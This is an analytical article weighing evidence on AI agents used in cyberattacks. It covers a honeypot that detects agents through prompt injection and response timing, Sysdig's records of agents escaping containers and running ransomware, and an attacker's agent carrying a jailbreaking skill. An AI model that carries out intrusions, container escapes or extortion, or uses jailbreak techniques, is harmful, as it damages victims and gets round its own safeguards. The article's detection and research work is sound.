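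Another problem with searching by hash is that changing a single character of a file changes its hash. If a program rewrites itself for every victim, a victim's copy will not match the one in a researcher's collection. The search works well for malware that stays the same, but it would have been a bad way to find the self-changing malware that vendors have warned about. There is little sign that such malware was spreading in early 2025.

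The sample covers only one company's customers, who have bought security software, and people without such software may encounter different malware. The company also stands to benefit from the study's conclusion that existing products already catch AI-enabled malware. The 12 alerts support that conclusion for the 12 files, but not for malware that nobody had collected.

An AI agent can attack a computer without leaving any unusual file on it. The agent can run on the attacker's machine, log in with a stolen password and use the same administrative tools as the victim's staff. A search for malware files would miss such an attack.

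### A decoy that tests for language models

A honeypot can detect an agent that brings no malware, because it records what visitors do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, has run since October 2024. The servers look poorly protected and offer SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer over the internet. The researchers placed them at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of them names that suggested sensitive government systems, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

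Almost every visitor to such a server is a script that guesses passwords or runs a fixed list of commands. To find language models among them, the researchers used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model is likely to read. They used places such as the server's welcome message to ask the visitor to do something that an ordinary attack wouldn't involve. A language model may comply, while a script can't understand the request and carries on as programmed.

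A person could also read the request and comply, so the researchers measure how quickly the visitor answers. In their trials, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were just as fast, so speed alone can't separate them from AI agents. The honeypot therefore counts a visitor as a "potential" AI agent if it follows the planted instructions and as a "confirmed" one if it also responds quickly.

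Reworr and Volkov give an example of each. One visitor followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it did not reveal its own instructions when prompted. Another also complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person playing along, though it could have been a slow agent.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents. The latest totals on the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, run into December 2025 and show 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, or about one confirmed agent per 5.5 million interactions. Potential agents did not become more common, with 8 in the first 8.1 million interactions and 6 in the next 8.5 million, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

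Even "14 agents" is slightly misleading, because the dashboard lists 14 attempts from seven internet addresses. Two of those addresses are nearly identical and may well belong to the same attacker. Together they account for six of the attempts. The three confirmed agents came from three separate addresses, in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

The huge number of total attempts may make agents look rarer than they are. The busiest address made 156,368 attempts, over 11,000 times as many as all the potential agents together. Scripts take so few resources to run that an attacker can target the whole internet with one for months, so agents' share of all attempts is a poor measure of their importance.

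The test may also miss agents because it requires a model to fall for a prompt injection, which AI developers try to train their models to resist. An agent that ignored the planted instructions would look like an ordinary script. An agent that followed them but reasoned at length before each command could exceed the time limit and be counted as potential, not confirmed. The researchers set that limit using a 2024 model, and many later models reason before they answer.

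Some agents may leave a honeypot before it can test them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper about identifying the models behind attacks, notes that attack agents can recognise and avoid honeypots, and cites work in which agents skip machines they suspect are decoys. More recent honeypots try to prevent this by adding fake files and services that fit what the agent has done so far.

Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their servers receive only a small fraction of the internet's traffic, offer only SSH and would not attract somebody who is after a particular company. They also note that their method is designed to detect autonomous agents, so it misses attackers who use a chatbot to write their scripts. They say the method is new and needs larger trials.

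Most of these problems would make the count too low, but it could also be too high. The test doesn't distinguish a criminal's agent from a curious researcher's, and the project was public from early on. With only three confirmed cases, a single researcher's agent would make up a third of the total.

### A ledger of published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) instead collects attacks that somebody has already written about. Daniel Miessler, who writes the technology and security newsletter Unsupervised Learning, runs the site. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explained that he had built it over the previous few weeks because he wanted to know how much attackers were really using AI. He expects it to contain mistakes and invites corrections.

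By November 17, 2026, the ledger listed 289 attacks since January 2023. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described, and in which AI use is either stated or credibly suspected. Every entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence grade | Attacks | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts |
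| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

A separate grade describes how much of the attack the AI carried out. In 197 cases it assisted a person, in 67 it was semi-autonomous and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. The ledger combines the 67 and the 25 into a group in which AI "did attack work":

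| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The two grades are easy to confuse. "Confirmed" means there is good evidence of AI use, even if a hacker only asked ChatGPT for help, as in several of the earliest confirmed entries. The ledger's definition of a cyberattack is also broad. Its older entries include a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, deepfake video calls and romance scams, in which AI supplied a voice or a face and people did everything else.

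Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database. At least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases therefore lack a second independent publisher. The grading may still be sound, because when an AI company finds an attacker in its own logs, nobody else may have the records to check. But accepting a case as confirmed often means trusting one organisation, which may also sell security products or AI models.

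The ledger's most striking result is the rise from 13 cases of AI attack work in 2025 to 79 in 2026, but part of that rise may come from how the ledger was made. According to the site, it counts what people noticed and wrote up, not what happened. In 2026, security companies had more reason to look for agents and more readers for their findings. Miessler also compiled the ledger late that year, when reports from 2026 were the easiest to find.

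Still, other evidence points to a real increase. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency also warned that AI was cutting attackers' costs, largely because attack frameworks are widely available and can run on cheap, capable open models or on other models accessed through illegal resellers. Before these frameworks existed, attackers who wanted an agent had to build one. Miessler keeps a second list, of 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven hacking. Published reports tie 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and 7 to confirmed breaches.

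### Five attacks in Switzerland

Governments can count attacks that never become public. On November 24, 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents against Swiss organisations. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and the attackers had succeeded in every case known by then.

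Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the public broadcaster SRF a fuller count of five attacks, four of them successful. Three had targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor the interview explains why the success rate was no longer 100%. Perhaps a report of a failed attack arrived between the advisory and the interview.

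Four successes in five attempts is unlikely to be the agents' true success rate. An organisation is far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, which may look like the scanning that every server on the internet receives all day. The smaller companies among the victims came forward voluntarily, so others may have stayed silent, and five attempts is best treated as a minimum.

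The methods were ordinary. The Swiss NCSC says that such agents exploit weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, in a fraction of the time a person would need. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the country's cyber chief as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The NCSC also reported that the number of attack agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October, but that figure counts tools, and one tool may carry out many attacks or none.

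### Why the totals differ

The counts measure different things over different periods:

| Count | What it counts | Data ends | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 42 | Malware files | June 2025 | 12 of 405 found on customers' computers |
| Palisade Research | Interactions with decoy servers | December 2025 | 14 potential agents, 3 of them confirmed, in 16,629,593 interactions |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published attacks | November 17, 2026 | 289 attacks, 92 in which AI did attack work |
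| Swiss NCSC | Attacks known to the agency | November 26, 2026 | 5 attacks, 4 successful |

FunkSec shows how much a count depends on its unit. It accounts for eight of the 12 files that Unit 42 found on customers' computers. The ledger lists it once, with strong evidence that AI assisted a person. The honeypot would record it only if someone used an AI agent to attack one of the decoys.

A single entry in the ledger can also represent a very large attack. According to The Hacker News, Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, reported in a bulletin that AI agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. A ledger of operations might list that campaign once, even though a count of victims would include every system.

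Timing explains much of the remaining gap. Of the 92 attacks in which AI reportedly did attack work, 79 date from 2026, after the honeypot's published data ends and long after Unit 42's does. The ledger has only 13 such attacks worldwide for 2025, so it would have been surprising if many of the agents behind them had also reached one of Palisade's decoys. The three projects' findings are therefore reasonably consistent in showing that autonomous AI attacks were rare in 2025. Only the ledger and the government agencies provide much information about 2026.

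A year of honeypot data from 2026 would help test the recent warnings about agents. If agents had become as common as those warnings suggest, more of them should have turned up at servers that look easy to break into. A flat count would be harder to interpret, because newer models might be better at ignoring the planted instructions.

None of these projects can show what share of all cyberattacks involves AI. Unit 42 began with samples that already had some link to AI, repetitive scripts make up most of the honeypot's total, and the ledger leaves out attacks without AI. Reading "45%" as "AI now carries out almost half of cyberattacks" would repeat the kind of mistake that Siegel and colleagues made with ransomware.

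### Autonomy and learning

The ledger's grades measure autonomy, which is how much an AI does without a person, not whether it learns. An agent that carries out a whole attack by itself but keeps nothing it learned would belong in the most autonomous category, while a tool that saves lessons from every attack might count only as assistance if a person must approve each step.

The rise to 79 cases in 2026 therefore doesn't show that attack tools learned anything. Tools with no memory could have produced the same rise if more attackers downloaded the same frameworks and AI companies released better models. Published reports rarely contain what the test for learning requires, and they are most likely to leave out a tool's failures. Even the Swiss count, which includes a failed attack, doesn't show whether the same attacker or tool was behind all five attacks or in what order they happened.

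The honeypot comes a little closer to showing adaptation, because a visitor that follows the planted instructions has read the server's reply and acted on it. This is the simplest form of in-session adaptation. An agent would show signs of retention only if it returned and behaved differently, but the dashboard lists a single attempt for each of the three confirmed agents.

The honeypot might undercount agents that learn. An agent that remembered the decoy from an earlier visit could stay away or ignore the planted text, and the honeypot would then miss it or misclassify it as a script. The search for malware files could also miss a program that kept changing, because the program would no longer match its known hash. A low count from either method is good evidence that simple, unchanging AI tools were rare, but weaker evidence about tools that change or remember.

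Government agencies describe adaptation directly. The Swiss NCSC writes that agents can react to defences "by switching to other known attack methods", but it describes this as a general capability and doesn't say whether it happened in the five Swiss cases. CSIRT Italia's bulletin, which draws partly on attacks the team observed, says that agents adapt their actions within seconds, according to The Hacker News. Both statements describe changes during an attack. A campaign like the one in Italy, with many break-ins in a few hours, could help show whether agents also learn from one break-in to the next, because investigators could check whether the agents needed fewer attempts on later systems than on similar earlier ones.

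## Sysdig's 2026 intrusions: inferring adaptation from recorded commands

To tell whether a tool adapted during an attack, researchers need a timestamped record of the attacker's commands, not just a count of attacks. Sysdig published several such records in 2026, and its researchers concluded that AI agents had carried out the attacks. They saw only what reached the targeted systems, so they had to infer from the commands whether a language model had written them and whether a person was guiding it.

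Sysdig calls this kind of attacker an "agentic threat actor", which Morin defines as "an operator whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent" rather than by a person at a keyboard. The word "operator" allows for a person who picks the target and supplies the tools.

### Four signs in the intrusion of May 10

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the first intrusion in which Clark's threat research team at Sysdig recorded an AI agent at work. On May 10, 2026, an attacker used a known flaw in marimo, a tool for running Python code in a web browser, to enter a server open to the internet. The attacker took two sets of cloud credentials from the server and used them to fetch a login key from an Amazon cloud account. The attacker then used that key to log in to a gateway server eight times and copied an internal database. The gateway phase lasted 113 seconds.

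Clark assumes that software sent the commands. He wants to establish whether someone wrote them beforehand or a model composed them during the attack, and he gives four signs of the latter.

One is a set of guesses about the database. Nothing on the gateway identified the application the database belonged to, yet the attacker asked for six tables by name. The names resemble those in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, but one of the six, a table for credentials, isn't in any Langflow release. Clark argues that nobody would put such a mismatch into a tested script, but a language model might well guess a plausible name.

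But the attacker had asked for a list of the database's tables eight seconds before requesting the credentials table. If the database returned the list, the attacker could have read the name there instead of guessing it. Clark does not print the database's replies. The request for the list, as printed, contains a quoting error that would normally make the database reject it. That would make a guess more likely, but the error may have been introduced during publication.

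The attacker also left a planning remark in the commands, a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". Clark writes that a script has no internal monologue, and that a person might leave such a remark but not while sending commands from six internet addresses at "sub-second cadence". But in the same paragraph he gives the pace as one block of commands every 10 seconds, and the blocks he gives times for are 8 to 22 seconds apart. The six addresses are also weak evidence, because the attacker used a cloud service that spread the traffic over many addresses, and Clark himself lists this among the common features of sophisticated scripts.

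Clark's third argument concerns the form of the output. The commands put markers between results, limited the length of replies, combined several database queries into one request and turned off the page-by-page display meant for human readers. These features suit a program that has to split up a reply and pass it to a model, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Clark concedes that a well-made script could have any one of them and relies on their combination. He also says the attacker discarded error messages "on every command", but none of the three database requests he prints does so. Discarding errors would be odd for an agent anyway, since it needs them to correct itself.

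Finally, the attacker reused values from earlier results. A file on the gateway contained the database password, and the attacker used it in the next requests to the database. In the cloud account, the attacker listed the stored secrets and fetched one of them about 20 seconds later. Each step depended on the result of the one before, which meets the definition of in-session adaptation whether or not a model was involved. Clark accepts that a script could do the same. He gives more weight to the fact that the attacker reused values that were easy to extract and otherwise guessed, but this argument depends on the disputed database guess.

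### A person with an assistant

The best alternative to Clark's explanation is that a person worked with a chatbot or coding assistant, pasting its commands into the gateway and the results back into the chat. The commands would contain the same markers and remarks, because a model would have written them either way. Clark argues mainly against a careful script and a person typing, and most of his signs don't distinguish an agent from a person copying and pasting.

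The timing is stronger evidence of an agent. A person could paste a prepared block of commands within 8 seconds, but would struggle to keep copying the reply, waiting for the model to answer and pasting the next block every 8 to 22 seconds. An assistant could also have written the whole sequence in advance, though a remark about seeing what else to do would be strange in a finished script. An agent is therefore the most likely explanation for the commands on the gateway, though this is less certain than Clark's word "unmistakable" suggests.

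### Sixty-nine minutes, not under an hour

The evidence that an agent carried out the whole attack is weaker. Clark writes that the attack took less than an hour from the first break-in to the copying of the database, but his timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes.

Clark also writes that the attacker first used the cloud credentials four minutes after stealing them. In the timeline, the first use comes 48 minutes after the attacker's session on the marimo server ended, and 62 minutes after the attacker began collecting credentials there. The first login to the gateway came almost exactly four minutes after the first use of the cloud credentials, so Clark may have assigned that interval to the wrong step. Both mistakes were still in his post on July 10, more than six weeks after publication. On July 21, Morin again wrote that the attack took "under an hour".

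Clark thought the attacker had spent the 48-minute gap moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. That was enough time for a person to do this by hand, look through what had been stolen and decide to continue. An automated system busy with other victims would leave the same gap, so the pause doesn't prove that a person stepped in. But Morin writes that an agentic threat actor "doesn't pause", and this attack did, so the record is poor evidence that an agent ran it without help from beginning to end. The stretch from the first cloud request to the last database query took just under six minutes, and an agent probably directed at least the last two minutes.

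### A hidden message

Nineteen days later, Sysdig recorded an attack with a better test for a language model. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker entered through the same marimo flaw and broke out of the container, the sealed-off environment where the application ran. The attacker then read passwords and keys stored for a whole cluster of applications.

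Text planted in one of the server's error messages pointed to another address on the server, and the attacker requested that address. Palisade Research's honeypot uses the same kind of test. The request is better evidence that a model was involved than the style of the commands, since anyone can copy a style. But Clark doesn't report how fast the request came, so a curious person could have sent it, or a simple program that follows every link it finds.

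The attacker seems to have adapted, too. Before sending any real code, the software sent harmless text to test its delivery method. It surveyed the ways out of the container, found that one was closed and used another. Clark writes that the attacker chose each step based on what the previous attempt returned. A programmer could have written a script that tries known routes in turn, so this part of the record would not be convincing without the planted text.

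### JADEPUFFER and the failed login

Sysdig's best-known case is an extortion attack from late June 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gives the operator that name and calls the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". By August, the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) called it "one of the first". The attacker entered a Langflow server through a flaw that had been public for more than a year, collected credentials and used the server to attack a second machine. There the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

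On the second machine, the agent created an administrator account for itself but could not log in with it. Clark gives the times of what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19:34:24 | The agent creates the account |
| 19:34:36 | Its login fails |
| 19:34:48 | It tries a default login and prepares a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | It deletes the account and creates it again by a different method |
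| 19:35:18 | Its login succeeds |

The widely quoted figure of 31 seconds is the time from the failed login to the agent's corrective step. The successful login, which showed that the correction worked, came 42 seconds after the failed one.

Clark thinks the original account failed because a helper program returned nothing, which left the account with a blank password. He credits the agent with an accurate diagnosis because its new method avoided that helper. He may be right, but the agent also changed the password, so the record cannot show which change mattered or whether the agent had identified the cause.

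Other failures strengthen the case for adaptation. A storage service replied in a different format from the one the agent had requested, and the agent's next program could read the new format. When a server rejected a forged login token, the agent gave up on that method. When a link to another database blocked a deletion, the agent removed the obstacle and tried again. Someone writing a script in advance would have had to foresee each of these problems. A person using an AI assistant would have had to keep exchanging text with it every 11 to 19 seconds during the login repair. Clark counts more than 600 distinct pieces of code in the whole operation, but he doesn't say how long it lasted, so readers can't calculate its average pace.

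JADEPUFFER also acted on planted text, as the May 29 attacker had. Clark lists the many comments in the agent's code as further evidence, though a model could have written those in advance. The sequence of specific failures and corrections is the best evidence of live adaptation in any of the three attacks.

### The person behind the agent

The agent ran only part of the operation. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that, according to Clark, a person set up the servers, chose the victim and started the attack. The agent logged in to the second machine's database with administrator credentials that it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained them earlier. This fits poorly with Clark's description of an extortion operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model.

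Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at the security company Expel, made a similar objection. He told Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that many reports had used the name JADEPUFFER for the agent, although Sysdig had given that name to the operator. Walton thought the operator was unskilled, because the attacker had not made sure to keep the key needed to restore the victim's data and had not supplied a Bitcoin address for the ransom.

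Both points are a little uncertain. The address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. It is also a working address with 737 recorded transactions, and Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled it. Clark says the program displayed the key once without saving or sending it, so even a victim who paid could not recover the data. But an agent reads what its programs display, so the key may be in the session log if the attacker kept one.

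CyberScoop also reports evidence that the attack involved several models, and mentions that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark's report lists such keys among the things the agent searched for. Searching for a company's keys does not show that the agent ran on that company's model, so the model or models behind JADEPUFFER remain unknown.

### Decoys and victims

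Sysdig doesn't say which of these systems were decoys, but its reports contain some clues:

| System | Clues | Probable status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marimo server, gateway and database, May 10 | Clark names no owner and mentions no planted text | Unclear |
| Marimo server and cluster, May 29 | Planted text in the server's replies | Decoy |
| JADEPUFFER's Langflow server | Planted text; Clark mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and logged | Decoy |
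| JADEPUFFER's second machine | Clark calls it the victim's production server and blacks out customer-related names | Real victim |

A "jail" is a closed-off environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a computer, and researchers often use one to study attackers safely. A company could in theory plant text on its real servers too, so the two "decoy" labels are probably correct but not certain.

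The attacker's code passed through the Langflow server, so Sysdig could watch the attack on the second machine from there and record the login failure in detail, even though the company apparently did not run that machine. The public evidence of damage therefore comes from one observer. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* notes that the victim's identity was not disclosed, and no victim has confirmed the loss in any of these accounts.

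An agent that corrects its mistakes on a decoy has adapted, so the timings are still useful. Its success there is less informative, because researchers build decoys to be easy to enter. For example, the May 29 attack can't show how often an agent would escape from a well-protected container.

### What changed before the second campaign

In July, JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the two campaigns through the email address in both ransom notes. In the first campaign, the agent encrypted data with improvised scripts and a built-in database function. In the second, the attacker had ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program that looks for about 180 file types, including those companies use to store AI models and training data.

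Clark considers the change consistent with "an operator investing in reusable infrastructure between campaigns". On that explanation, people improved the ransomware, perhaps with AI's help, although the word "evolves" could suggest that the agent had taught itself to build a better version. ENCFORGE also fixes the lost-key problem by encrypting each key so that only the attacker can recover it. This looks like a lesson from the first campaign, but the operator could have learned it from Sysdig's first report, which had publicly described the mistake.

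During the second campaign, the agent tried and failed to download ENCFORGE to the server. Over about five and a half minutes, it then wrote a series of scripts to break out of the container and run the program on the host machine. Clark says each version corrected a specific failure in the one before. This is again adaptation within a session, but on a harder problem than the login.

The agent may have been solving the wrong problem, though. Sysdig's researchers later found ENCFORGE on the attacker's server under a slightly different name, and found no file under the name the agent had requested. Unless the attacker renamed the file afterwards, the download failed because of a naming mistake that the agent never noticed. The agent's final script also tried to copy ENCFORGE from the folder where the agent had just found it missing. Clark calls the escape "working", but doesn't explain how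 the program would have got into that folder or say how many files it encrypted.

The two visits to one server show little about whether the agent retained anything between them. Somebody or something had kept the server's address, but a line in the operator's notes would be enough for that. On the second visit the agent searched for credentials again, as it would have on an unfamiliar machine, though it may have been looking for new ones. Clark also writes that JADEPUFFER's response to planted text recurred in sessions weeks apart. An agent that remembered the first planted message and recognised it as a trap would presumably have ignored the next one, so the repeated response is weak evidence that the agent did not retain that lesson.

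Each change that these records tie to an agent took place within a single attack. The evidence for adaptation within a session is strong for JADEPUFFER, good for May 29 and moderate for May 10. One intrusion cannot show learning between attacks, however well the agent recovers from its mistakes, because there is no later target to compare it with. After 42 seconds, JADEPUFFER's agent had a method that worked on one machine. Whether it would have used that method immediately on the next similar machine depends on what its scaffold saved, and Clark had no access to the agent's instructions or configuration. To find out, investigators would need the attacker's own files, like those that Unit 42 found exposed.

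## The DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign: an attacker's own logs

The attacker's files that Unit 42 examined became public through a mistake by the attacker's own agent. In response to a command sent over the messaging app Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the server could read his access keys, attack scripts, target lists and logs of the agent's sessions. The logs show the agent giving up on one kind of target and choosing another, a change that victims' records could hardly have shown. They don't show it breaking into anything, and every breach Unit 42 confirmed in its July 2026 report came from the attacker's manual work.

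The attacker goes by the names knaithe and KnYuan and is based in Zhuhai, China. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers believe he acted independently of any state. His agent combined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold from the AI company Nous Research.

### What an attacker's logs add

A server under attack records only the requests that reach it. In this campaign, one server's owner might have noticed a failed attack, and another's might have noticed a request for its software version. Neither could have known that the same agent made both, or that it had started looking for other software because the attack failed. The agent did that research on public websites, where no victim would see it. Unit 42's search for malware files would have missed the agent too.

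The logs also contain what the model wrote between commands, including comments on the last result and ideas for the next step. Clark, by contrast, had to infer from JADEPUFFER's commands what that agent had noticed. The reason a model gives may not be the cause of its next action, but if a comment names an obstacle and the next command deals with it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed similar records: prompts that the security team Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines.

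Unit 42 recovered no instructions from knaithe to the agent after the initial task. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, concludes that he sent one instruction "and walked away". That may be right, but he could also have sent later messages that nobody recovered. The Telegram command that exposed the files shows that he gave the agent at least one other order at some point.

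### The session of May 7

Unit 42 describes one session step by step and dates it to May 7, 2026. (A caption in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* gives May 5.)

The agent began with Langflow, the tool for building AI applications that JADEPUFFER also attacked. It downloaded published attack code for a known flaw and used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find 84 Langflow servers. A scan found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it works only if certain access settings are open, and on this server they were not. The agent noted that it was "stuck", that 84 servers was a small number, and that the number it could exploit was "probably 0". It then decided to look for flaws in more widely used software.

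The agent then counted the installations it could find of ten product families and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular new attack code. It chose n8n, a tool for automating routine office work, which had a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The attack code for that flaw had 258 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the code widely, although many people star code they never run. The device search engine listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

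The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese installations and probed about 40. Most did not respond, but three ran vulnerable versions. One of the three had the kind of web forms the attack needed, but they all required a login. The agent then looked at the attack code again and noted for the first time that the form had to be open to the public. It scanned more than 50 other addresses without finding such a form, and the recovered data ends there.

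The agent adapted within the session, and the evidence for this is unusually direct. It put together its own list of products and gave a reason for its choice, whereas a script would have needed someone to write the list first.

The agent learned little from its first failure, though. The Langflow attack had failed because of an access setting, but the agent treated the problem as a shortage of targets and looked for more widely used software. It then chose another attack that depended on an access setting. Unit 42 writes that the agent considered how exploitable each candidate was, but the agent evidently overlooked this requirement until it had found vulnerable servers.

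Unit 42 was more impressed by the agent's speed, and says it did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but gives no basis for this estimate. At five minutes per address, a person could check 40 servers in under three and a half hours, and an ordinary scanner could do it in seconds. Most of the hundreds of hours would therefore have to come from comparing products and reading about flaws. Unit 42 also thinks the agent probably limited its sample to save computing power, but a search that returned 100 results at a time would have had the same effect.

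### The breaches made by hand

Knaithe had more success without the agent. The attacks that Unit 42 lists were:

| Software | Carried out by | Targets reported | Confirmed breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow | Agent | 84 servers found, 1 of them vulnerable | None |
| n8n | Agent | About 100 addresses sampled, 3 vulnerable versions found | None |
| Citrix NetScaler, which handles remote access to company networks | Knaithe | No total given | Data taken from 3 organisations |
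| marimo, the Python tool in Sysdig's May cases | Knaithe | No total given | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat, a web server | Knaithe | 9 servers | None |
| A Windows service for private network connections | Knaithe | 3 systems | None |

There were more than 460 targets in total, and the record of manual successes may be incomplete. Unit 42 also found evidence of batch attacks on an unknown number of systems, which were listed in a file that knaithe had deleted.

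The table doesn't show that knaithe was a better hacker than his agent, because they used different flaws against different software. Both of the agent's attacks needed settings that its targets didn't have. If it had been given the NetScaler flaw, the agent might have succeeded too.

The manual attacks may also have involved AI. Knaithe maintained a program that collected reports of new flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent him alerts. He had also given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where he developed attack code. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable", but without chat logs it could not determine what, if anything, Codex did there. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the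 campaign.

Knaithe attacked a government body in Malaysia repeatedly over several days, refining his method and using a proxy on later attempts to hide where he was connecting from. Paganini (2026) observes in *AI Runs the Hack* that the automated runs never showed this kind of patience. The human attacker's changes between attempts are also the campaign's clearest example of experience carrying over from one session to another.

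### How the agent got the credit

Some accounts attribute knaithe's breaches of three organisations to the agent. A reader who believes that the agent failed at first and later carried out these breaches will naturally conclude that it learned to do better.

IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) lists NetScaler among the agent's targets and reports that the agent took login cookies from three systems. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, contradicts itself. According to its summary, the attacker used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems, but the explanation below correctly attributes the successful attacks to manual work.

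The confusion may have started with Unit 42, which writes in its summary that the agent's research led it to switch to seven higher-value flaws. Unit 42's table lists five of the seven as manual, and the agent had abandoned another, the Langflow flaw, before it began that research. Only the n8n flaw could fit the claim. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the claim directly above a list that labels most of the seven flaws manual.

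The security company Deepwatch claims that intelligence the AI gathered let knaithe move quickly to manual attacks. Unit 42 describes the manual attacks as separate and doesn't report that they used the agent's research. Deepwatch also writes that he stole cloud credentials and installed a back door on the marimo systems, but Unit 42 reports neither. Deepwatch names Sysdig as its other source, so it may have merged two sets of attacks.

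Other outlets, including Cybersecurity Dive, distinguished the agent's failures from knaithe's breaches. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* and UT Austin RSOC are careful accounts but undercount the breaches, mentioning three confirmed victims and leaving out the 11 marimo systems.

### What the agent stored

Unit 42 concludes that knaithe's setup was "designed to retain and reuse successful procedures across sessions". If it worked that way, it would be one of the few known attack tools that learn anything from one attack to the next. The evidence includes three "skills", which are written procedures that Hermes Agent can load when it needs them:

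| Skill | Purpose | Origin according to Unit 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | Getting a language model to ignore its safety training | Supplied with Hermes Agent |
| Web-terminal attacks | Attacking a type of web connection that lacks a login | Custom-made |
| Target search | Using knaithe's own script to query the device search engine | Custom-made |

Unit 42 credits knaithe with the custom skills, but Hermes Agent can also write skills itself. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes the software as "self-improving" because it saves reusable procedures and loads them in future sessions. Nous Research also says on its website that the agent creates skills when it solves hard problems. So "custom-made" could mean that knaithe wrote a skill, that the agent wrote it after an attack, or that he asked the agent to write it. The target-search skill relies on his script, so he probably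 contributed to that one.

Usage records might settle the question. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a component that tracks how often the agent uses the skills it has written, but Unit 42 doesn't mention any such records from knaithe's server.

It is also unclear whether any of the skills came from an attack. The jailbreaking skill came with the software, and Knaithe could have prepared the target-search skill before the agent attacked anything. The web-terminal skill is the most likely to have come from experience, but Unit 42 doesn't report an attack in which the agent developed or used it. The agent queried the device search engine many times on May 7, so it may well have used the target-search skill. If so, stored instructions influenced a session, but this would count as retention only if they came from an earlier attack.

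The phrase "successful procedures" is puzzling as well, because the May session contains no successful break-in to learn from. The agent could still have saved a good way of searching, or a warning that n8n forms usually require a login, but Unit 42 mentions neither.

There is also no sign that a later session went better, because Unit 42 traces only one session in detail. Controlled tests, by contrast, can compare an agent's performance with and without its stored skills. Knaithe's files show that he had the means for retention, but not that the agent learned from one attack and used the lesson in another, and they don't support the term "self-improving".

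### How close the agent came

Unit 42 argues that "the margin of failure was narrow", because only the targets' settings stopped the agent. Knaithe was an opportunist, and an attacker who will hit any target needs only one badly configured server among thousands.

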